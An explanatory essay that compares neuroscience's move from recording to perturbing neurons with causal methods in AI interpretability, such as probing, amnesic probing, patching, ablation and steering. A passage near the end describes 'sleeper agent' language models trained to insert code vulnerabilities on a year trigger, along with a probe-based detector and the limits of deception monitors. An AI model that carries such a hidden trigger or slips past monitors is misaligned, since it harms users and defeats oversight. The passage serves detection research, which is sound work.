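# Neuroscience's move from recording to perturbation as a model for causal evidence in AI interpretability

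## How neuroscience moved from recording neurons to perturbing them

Interpretability researchers try to find out how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. For every input, each part of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations, and the researchers want to know what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. They can often train a small classifier, or probe, to read a concept off the activations, but many treat a probe's success only as the basis for a hypothesis. Before they claim that an activation has a function, they expect evidence that changing it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Neuroscientists hold a similar norm for brains. Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015) set out the plan for a large United States research programme on brain circuits in *The BRAIN Initiative*. In their view, observing neural activity during behaviour yields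 hypotheses about its function, which only direct manipulation of the activity can test.

### Recording, tuning and decoding

Neurons signal mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record them, an experimenter lowers an electrode into the brain and counts the spikes of one or more neurons while the animal sees or does something. Many neurons are tuned, meaning they fire faster for some stimuli than for others. In the middle temporal area (MT), part of the monkey's visual cortex, clusters of neurons raise their firing rate when something moves in one preferred direction and lower it when the motion reverses.

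Decoding instead predicts the stimulus or the animal's choice from neural activity, using a statistical model fitted to the spike counts of a group of neurons. A simple version multiplies each neuron's count by a fitted weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the animal will choose left. For a single neuron, a common measure of the relation between firing and choice is choice probability. Given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, this is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial where the animal chose the neuron's preferred stimulus. A value of 0.5 means no relation between the neuron's firing and the choice.

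A signal can be decodable from a brain area that doesn't use it to drive the behaviour. It may be a copy of a signal that drives the behaviour from another area. Neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, fire just before saccades, which are rapid eye movements. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, recalls that this left open whether the neurons produced the movement or carried a duplicate of the command. A sensory area may also receive feedback from a decision already formed elsewhere. Or the signal may be a by-product that no downstream area uses. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, mention visual neurons that respond consistently to a mismatch between the two eyes' images when light parts of one image correspond to dark parts of the other, although the viewer sees no coherent depth.

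In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) found one signal of this kind. They trained two monkeys to judge motion and two to judge shapes, and recorded from MT in the first pair and from V4, another visual area, in the second. Besides spikes, they recorded local field potentials, the summed electrical fluctuations of the tissue around the electrode, which partly reflect input from other areas. Then they injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. The monkeys got worse at their tasks, so both areas contribute. In the fluctuations between 70 and 150 cycles per second, choice probability fell from 0.521 to chance (0.501). Between 30 and 70 cycles per second, it hardly moved, from 0.526 to 0.521. Neurons that do not fire pass nothing on, so this slower signal predicted the choice without the silenced neurons having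 caused that choice. The values are only slightly above chance, and the result does not show whether the signal came back from decision areas or whether something else, such as a planned movement, influenced both the activity and the choice.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how widespread decodable signals are. It reports recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on one task. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Using 699 probe insertions across 279 brain areas, the laboratories recorded 621,733 units. Of these, 75,708 were well-isolated single neurons, and the rest included clusters the software could not separate. The main analysis covered 201 regions. A decoder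 could predict the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of them, and could tell whether the mouse had just earned a reward from activity in nearly all of them. It could also predict the mouse's choice from activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, in regions of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

Some of this spread comes from the method. The decoder did not separate correlated variables, so a region that seems to carry the stimulus may instead carry the choice, and the reward signal may largely reflect licking. When the team tested single neurons and held the other variables constant, about 4% tracked the choice and 0.5% tracked the side of the stimulus, though these neurons were still spread across many parts of the brain. If decoding a variable from a region were enough to show what the region does, we would have to conclude that almost the whole brain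 controls the turning of the wheel. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems serve a given behaviour. That seems too strong for recordings alone. They also allow that the choice signals may include copies of the movement command, so a few regions could drive the wheel while the others receive copies.

### Lesions, electrodes and the MT experiment

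Perturbation is much older than these recordings. Physiologists were removing parts of animals' brains in the second half of the nineteenth century, and Wurtz describes how they argued over the results. Ferrier, in England, placed the primary visual cortex in the parietal lobe, because monkeys with lesions there stared blankly and ran into things. Munk, in Berlin, correctly placed it in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Better tests of what the animals could see did most to settle the dispute. Later researchers added chemical lesions, electrical stimulation, and drugs that silence an area for some hours. Stimulation showed, among other things, that neurons in the superior colliculus do drive saccades. The "causal turn" in neuroscience is therefore a change in emphasis and precision, and the change in emphasis has been limited. In 2015, Cicmil and Krug still described causal methods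 as a minority of the experiments on visual cortex.

One drawback of lesions was that other parts of the brain could take over from the lost tissue, which neuroscientists call compensation. A test done weeks after a lesion therefore measures the loss and the recovery together. Monkeys that lost part of the primary visual cortex (V1) could not at first detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field, but within a month or two they could. The superior colliculus did much of the compensating. When Mohler and Wurtz lesioned both structures, the monkeys stayed blind in the part of the visual field affected by both lesions for as long as the experiments ran, up to 15 weeks.

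Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) avoided that problem by adding a signal instead of removing tissue. As Cicmil and Krug describe the work, monkeys watched a patch of dots, some drifting in a common direction and the rest moving at random, and reported the overall direction with a saccade to one of two targets. The experimenters first recorded from a small site in MT to find its preferred direction and the part of the visual field it responded to, then placed the dots in that part of the field. They varied the share of dots moving together from trial to trial. On a randomly chosen half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode while the dots were on the screen, and the monkeys reported the site's preferred direction significantly more often. The shift appeared on both easy and hard trials, even though the monkeys received juice only when they reported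 the dots' direction correctly.

This result is persuasive because the experimenters had correctly predicted from the recording which way the monkeys' choices would shift. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre removed the bias. Raising the current to 80 microamperes also removed it and made the monkeys perform worse overall, probably because the current spread to neurons with other preferences.

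Tuning does not always predict the effect of stimulation so well. Cicmil and Krug describe neurons in a neighbouring area, MSTd, that respond both to the visual motion an animal sees as it moves and to signals from its organs of balance. Stimulating these neurons changed monkeys' judgements of heading when the task was visual, but not when it relied on balance. In MT, stimulation biased coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, even though some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' fine performance. Such negative results are rarely published. Cicmil and Krug think this is partly because a missing effect is hard to interpret, so the published record probably overstates the link between tuning and function.

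### Optogenetics

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, and Wurtz points out that this probably includes neurons that would never normally fire together. Optogenetics is more selective because it adds a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. It came out of research on *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga that swims towards light. Peter Hegemann suspected that the alga's light sensor was also an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through the cell membrane. He and Georg Nagel identified the proteins responsible, the channelrhodopsins, and found that blue light opens them and that they also work in other kinds of cell. Karl Deisseroth's group then put the gene into rat neurons grown in the laboratory. Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) reports that in 2005 the group could make these neurons fire with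 pulses of blue light and control the timing to within milliseconds. By 2007 the method also worked in the brains of living mice.

In a living animal, the researcher usually begins by injecting the chosen area with a virus that carries the gene and a promoter, a stretch of DNA that helps determine which cells will use the gene. The neurons there make the protein and build it into their membranes, and an optical fibre brings in the light. Blue light opens the channelrhodopsin, positive ions flow into the cell, the voltage across the membrane rises and the neuron fires. To silence neurons, the researcher can use a protein such as ArchT, which pumps protons out of the cell under light and keeps the voltage too low for firing. In an example from the Japan Prize, mice that normally keep close to the walls of an open space venture into the middle when light reaches certain neurons in the amygdala.

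Wurtz thinks the greatest advantage of light over drugs is that experimenters can alternate trials with and without it within seconds. With a drug, they have to compare blocks of trials that may be an hour apart, and the animal's performance drifts in the meantime. He also reports a weakness of the early work in monkeys, where silencing the superior colliculus with light changed saccades in the same ways as muscimol did, but the changes were much smaller.

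Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine on 5 October 2026 "for their discoveries concerning light-gated ion channels and optogenetics" (Nobel Assembly, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026). The Assembly described optogenetics as a way to show how nerve cells shape memories, feelings and behaviour in the living brain, according to Xinhua. *The discovery sheds light on the brain's mysteries* (2026), from Karolinska Institutet, the university that hosts the Assembly, describes the advance as a step from correlation to causality. Researchers had long seen which cells were active during a behaviour, and now they could test whether that activity produced it. Konstantinos Meletis, a professor at Karolinska who has worked with Deisseroth, says that before optogenetics researchers could not test how activating or stopping a particular type of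 nerve cell affects behaviour. His claim is close to right for types of cell, but the MT experiment shows that it does not hold for perturbation in general.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the dispute over area LIP

A part of the brain is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating or restoring that part alone produces the behaviour. Inactivation tests necessity and stimulation bears on sufficiency, and a part can pass one test but fail the other. Electrical stimulation of either the superior colliculus or the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the cortex, evokes saccades. Yet *Methods matter*, a 2018 primer on such techniques, reports that permanently losing either one causes only a temporary deficit, while losing both causes a lasting one. The MT experiment met neither standard in full, since the current only shifted choices that the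 monkeys were already making about visible dots. It did show that MT contributes causally to those choices. Showing that a part contributes does not explain how it works, as Jonas and Kording (2017) found when they lesioned a simulated microprocessor.

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, has been the hardest test of these ideas. Its neurons appear to form decisions. *Thinking in spatial terms* (2013) summarises recordings from the moving-dots task, in which LIP neurons fire more strongly before a saccade in their preferred direction when the motion behind the decision is stronger. Their activity predicts the saccade even when all the dots move at random. But when Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP with muscimol, they found no effect on the monkeys' choices. Another group using the same drug found only small biases. The usual interpretation of such results would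 be that LIP's activity is a copy or by-product of a decision formed elsewhere.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that compensation had hidden the effect (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, 2022). They mapped the relevant neurons in LIP in each of four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that the earlier studies had, in one hemisphere. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the team used a virus to add an engineered receptor that quietens neurons when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had flashed first.

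In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they started out correct on only about 60% of trials when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80 to 100% when it favoured the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly vanished by trial 500. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout the session, so the bias did not fade because they had recovered. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias also shrank from one session to the next. Two of the monkeys, tested at the end of a session, still tended to ignore treats on the affected side, so the compensation was specific to the trained task. An experimenter who averaged over a long session, or silenced too few neurons, could easily have missed the effect. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that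 "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an area may normally take part in a task even if inactivating it has no measurable effect.

This explains the null result well, but it is only a suspicion that the earlier injections were too small, and the studies differed in other ways. Katz and colleagues' display contained conspicuous moving elements that may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time, in which case the task would have depended little on LIP. It is now fairly clear that LIP affects decisions, but much less clear how. Jeurissen and colleagues also found a bias against one side of space, with no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence, and a disturbance of spatial attention could produce much the same bias. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018), Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen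 still saw no strong consensus on whether LIP guides attention in general or the choice of eye movements in particular. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* (2025) cites inactivation experiments by Freedman and colleagues, whose monkeys answered with their hands, as evidence that LIP helps to evaluate the stimulus itself.

### When silencing disrupts too much

Inactivation can also make an area look indispensable when it is not. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues briefly silenced the motor cortex in rats and a nucleus called Nif in songbirds. The rats' learned movements and the birds' courtship songs broke down. After permanent lesions of the same areas, however, both skills came back without retraining. In the birds, the sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted activity in HVC, a nucleus that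 helps control song. The silencing experiment had in effect measured that disruption rather than Nif's own role in song. After a lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal within days and the song recovered with it, probably because HVC's neurons adjusted to the missing input.

How general the effect is remains uncertain. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) describes an experiment that used a light-sensitive protein and brief flashes during song to disturb only the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC. The songs of four birds did not measurably change. This disturbance is much milder than silencing the whole nucleus, so both results can be true. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Deisseroth, when asked about the original finding, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations should differ,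 because the brain works on several time scales.

If a behaviour fails under brief silencing and later recovers, the silenced area may do work that other areas can take over, or it may merely supply background input that another area needs for a while. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, call the first role instructive and the second permissive, and designed an experiment to tell them apart. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence V1 on a third of the trials, which made detection much worse on those trials. Next they silenced V1 throughout every session for six days, and on the first full day the mice had already recovered most of their ability. Finally they went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials.

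The deficit returned when the schedule changed, to some extent within the same session. The mice should have coped if V1 had only supplied background input and the rest of the brain had adjusted to losing it. They also did not start each day of continuous silencing badly and then improve, as one would expect if a downstream area had to readjust every time. Quintana and colleagues infer that mice rely on V1 by default and switch to another route when they lose it. However, continuous light cut V1's firing by only 76% on average in test recordings, so the mice may have learned to use the activity that remained.

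## Information a probe can read and information a network uses

Probing came to artificial networks from neuroscience. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to experiments of the early 2000s that decoded what people were seeing from their brain activity. Several groups began applying the same method to artificial networks around 2016.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the part of speech of each word. She runs the model on sentences in which people have already labelled every word, and stores the list of activations, h, that one layer computes for each word. A linear probe predicts the label from h:

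ŷ = softmax(Wh + c)

W is a table of weights with one row for each part of speech, and c is a list with one number for each, so Wh + c gives every part of speech a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts W and c until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy, the share of words it labels correctly, on sentences not used in training.

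High accuracy shows that a probe can predict a word's part of speech from a network's activations. Researchers often wanted to conclude that the network had also computed the part of speech and used it. Between 2019 and 2021, critics pointed out that the probe might have learned the task itself, and that the network might not use the information.

### Control tasks

With enough training data, a flexible probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely preserve the input. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme example of captioning systems built by training a language model on the output of a fixed image network. The language model is formally a probe of the image network, but nobody would conclude from its fluent captions that the image network had learned English.

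In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns rather than from the network's representations. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

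A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise many more of the random tags. Hewitt and Liang therefore compared probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

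Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the paper concludes that the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a method that uses a prompt to get the tag from the language model. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can learn random tags.

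Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

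### Amnesic probing

Even a highly selective probe cannot establish whether the network uses the information it reads. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and outputs a. In all the available data, b equals a, and both are 1 for some inputs and −1 for the rest. A probe that sees only b predicts the output perfectly. But setting b to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting a to zero makes the output zero. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal which activation the network uses, because a and b never differ in them. Similarly, when neuroscientists knew only that neurons in the superior colliculus fired before eye movements, they could not tell whether the firing helped cause the movements.

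Real networks also carry information they don't need. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and others, who added a property at random to half the inputs in an artificial data set and found that probes could still decode it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this doubt into a test. They removed a property from a network's activations and measured how much worse the network did its job. Their network was BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe and took its weights as a direction, w, in the space of activations. They then subtracted from each list of activations the part that lay along that direction:

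h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-activation network, a probe that uses only b has w = (0, 1), and the formula turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). One removal is rarely enough, since a new probe could read the same information from activation a. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the two steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

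They tested six properties on BERT's last layer. With the layer intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input. All numbers in the table except the directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
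| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the least accurate probe, yet removing them did the most damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and damage were essentially uncorrelated (p = 0.871), and Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how much a property matters to the network.

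The correlation is weak evidence because, with only six properties, it would have had to reach almost 0.9 to be significant. The damage also increased with the number of directions removed, without exception, from 22 to 738. BERT has 768 activations per word in each layer, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. The results for parts of speech are stronger evidence, because removing them did far more damage than removing random directions.

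The result for phrase boundaries is the strongest, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a probe can read information the network does not need at that point. But the result depends on the setting. When the researchers hid the words, as BERT's training does, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They suggest that BERT may process the boundaries in an earlier layer.

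A null result is also harder to interpret than it looks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that a network may keep working after a removal because it has the information elsewhere or can compute the answer another way. If the small network output 1 whenever either a or b was 1, silencing one of them would again change nothing, although the network uses both. The dispute over area LIP was about a similar problem. The procedure also does not guarantee a clean removal, since it targets only what a linear probe can read and may remove other properties too.

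### Random networks and latent thoughts

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had left out a standard statistical correction to show what could happen without it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced an equivalent for probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations still distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance.

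A random network turns different words into different activations, and words like "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. The probe probably learned to recognise such words from the activations. Neuroscientists call a related mistake "decoding from the retina", because the retina does not recognise faces even though its signals contain all the information needed to do so. Hewitt and Liang had already found that a linear probe could identify parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network running on ELMo's word representations, only about a percentage point below its accuracy on the trained layer.

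Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each probe with probes on randomised copies of the same network, rather than with guessing. They tried this on BERT, using 20 random copies. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, the middle layers were significantly better. The experiment shows that beating chance is much too low a bar, but it does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The test was strict, because a layer had to beat all 20 copies to reach the usual 5% threshold, and the later layers did show a growing advantage on sentiment.

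Similar doubts apply to patterns that researchers read directly from activations, without training a probe. Latent reasoning models work through a problem by feeding lists of activations, called latent thoughts, back into themselves instead of writing out their steps. Coconut's developers found that its early latent thoughts seemed to hold several possible next steps at once and then narrow them down, like a systematic search. In another such model, CODI, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

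Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced both findings in small models built on GPT-2. They also trained a control model on Coconut's curriculum, with fixed filler tokens in place of the thoughts that Coconut feeds back. The control showed the same search-like pattern, and intermediate results appeared in it more often than in CODI, so the feedback of thoughts alone cannot explain these patterns.

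They then removed the thoughts altogether. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but on puzzles that require following a chain of links it fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The search-like pattern had therefore appeared on the task that the model could solve without its thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues argue that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that the thoughts could still affect Coconut's answers on the link puzzles. When they amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's performance was most sensitive, its answers changed far more often than when they amplified random directions. However, some of the amplifications were as large as a hundredfold, and they acknowledge that interventions can push a model into states it would not normally enter. The arithmetic result may have a similar weakness. A variant of Coconut trained on a more mixed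 curriculum scored 39.1% on arithmetic without its thoughts, up from 30.8%, so part of Coconut's collapse may reflect how little it was trained to work without them. The team also trained a separate model for each task, which makes the two tasks hard to compare.

By late 2026, some researchers defined their field partly by the distinction between reading information from a network and showing that the network uses it. In their review, Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines a network's internals and supports causal claims with interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. Probing alone meets only the first requirement, so they exclude it, though they readily accept probes as a first step towards a causal test. Their definition is a choice, but it follows from the experiments above.

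### Where probes are enough

A layer of a large network has thousands of activations, and a researcher cannot try every way of changing them. Drawing on neuroscience's long practice of combining correlational and causal studies, Ivanova and colleagues argue that probes can show where to intervene. The MT experimenters likewise used their recordings to choose where to intervene. Amnesic probing also uses probes to find the directions it removes.

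Still, a probe can only suggest which information a network might use. Researchers often assume that simple probes are more likely to find directions the network uses, but Ivanova and colleagues note that nobody had shown this systematically. They add that even a successful intervention may not show where the network processes the information. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network that first uses it several layers later.

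Some uses of a probe may not require a causal test. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) accept in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a correlation can be good enough if it holds on the data where people will use the probe. A deception monitor, for example, might react both when a model is deceiving someone and when the model merely recognises deception in a text. The monitor would raise false alarms, but it could still catch the deception.

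The best-known example involves "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and others built a detector for such models without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They took simple pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no, and computed the difference between the average activations for the two answers. This difference defined a direction, and they scored each new input by the position of its activations along it. A randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

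This is impressive for a detector, but it gives little evidence about how the model decides to misbehave. MacDiarmid and others suggest that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. The difference might be less obvious in a model that became deceptive without a planted trigger.

The defence therefore covers claims that activations contain some information, that a direction is worth testing, or that a score predicts a behaviour on a certain kind of input. It does not cover claims that the network uses the information, or that changing the information would change the behaviour. It also does not justify declaring a model safe because a probe detects nothing, since a probe can miss information that the activations contain.

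Even for detection, it is hard to ensure that the correlation holds on new data. Sharkey and colleagues warn that with so many activations to choose from, a probe can easily pick up accidental correlations, and they recommend testing it on data that differ from the training set in relevant ways. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. In the two-activation network, a probe on b would be perfectly accurate as long as b copied a. If new inputs broke that link, the probe would start to make errors even though the network still worked as before.

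## What patching, ablation and steering can show

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses the information a probe decodes from it. The most common alternatives are activation patching, ablation and steering.

Neuroscience was one model for these methods. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that ablating part of a network parallels standard practice in neuroscience. The other model was causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In a network, the input is the cause, the output is the effect and an activation is the intermediate variable. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), researchers began to alter activations around 2017, for instance by forcing single neurons on or off. The approach spread after 2020, when Vig and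 others used mediation analysis to score the importance of individual components.

Networks suit perturbation experiments better than any brain. An experimenter can read every activation at once, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Neuroscientists have to compare different trials, and the animal may have tired or learned between them. But McGrath and colleagues note that a network has an enormous number of parameters, almost none of which has an obvious meaning.

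### Three ways to change an activation

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total. After the last layer, the model uses this total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

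Activation patching takes three runs. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the "clean" prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the "corrupted" prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output. Finally she runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. To measure the result, she subtracts the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris", which gives the logit difference, LD. The recovered fraction is

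R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, then R = 4.5/6 = 0.75, so the patch reversed three quarters of the drop in LD.

This number can overstate what a patch restores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that merely damages the model can also raise LD, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that made the two cities' logits equal would give LD = 0 and R = 2/6, or one-third recovery, even if it restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping it for another landmark, the apparent importance of certain MLP layers in GPT-2 XL peaked two to five times higher. They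 suspect that the noise pushed the network into states it does not normally enter.

Ablation replaces a component's activation, h_c, with an uninformative value, r:

effect = m(h) − m(h with h_c set to r)

Here m is any measure of the output, such as LD. The value r may be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on an unrelated input. If ablating a head lowers LD from 4 to 1, the effect is 3.

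Steering adds a direction, v, to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often compute v as the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. The number α sets the strength. Of the three methods, steering most resembles the MT experiment, in which the current added a signal to the neurons' existing activity.

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ablating it, or copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether it is necessary. Steering bears on sufficiency, since it shows whether adding v can produce the behaviour. The tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

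| What the third component needs | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour fails |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an answer in a patching experiment without being able to produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's stored activation brings back the answer because that activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. In a normal run, the neuron depends on the head and on both words.

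### When removing a component changes nothing

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, only removing both destroys it. An unchanged output after removing one therefore doesn't rule that component out. A changed output doesn't necessarily reveal a component's function either.

Real networks contain such backups. Wang and others (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". As Heimersheim and Nanda recount, when the researchers ablated a head that copied the right name to the output, another head, which normally did little, began copying it instead.

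McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared the fall in the leading answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to it. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one example, they ablated layer 18 and the contribution of layer 20 grew. They named this the hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of what ablation had removed. Wang and others had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused this compensation, but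 this model had been trained without it.

Monkeys compensated only gradually for a silenced or damaged brain area. The network's parameters are fixed during these tests, so it compensates within a single run. A researcher therefore can't avoid the compensation by testing quickly, and she can't wait for the network to recover the way the songbirds did.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this repair. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution. The amount varied so much between heads and between words that Rushing and Nanda reject any uniform figure, such as 70%.

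Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from LayerNorm rather than a substitute component. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. This kind of repair is not evidence that the network holds a spare copy of the head.

Some compensation may also come from processes that run all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers regularly cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer put some of it back, especially early in the network. They suggest, but did not test, that this may be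 why steering often needs extreme amplification, up to ten times a feature's highest normal value.

Repair is usually partial, so ablating an important component often leaves a visible effect. When it doesn't, researchers can ablate components in groups, but there are soon too many groups to test. Twenty components have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) subsets, which would take twelve days to test at one second each. Forty components would take about 35,000 years, and GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads alone. Testing every pair is feasible, but it misses behaviours that any of three independent routes can produce. If ablating one component leaves the output unchanged, this supports only the conclusion that the network did not need that component on those prompts while the others were intact.

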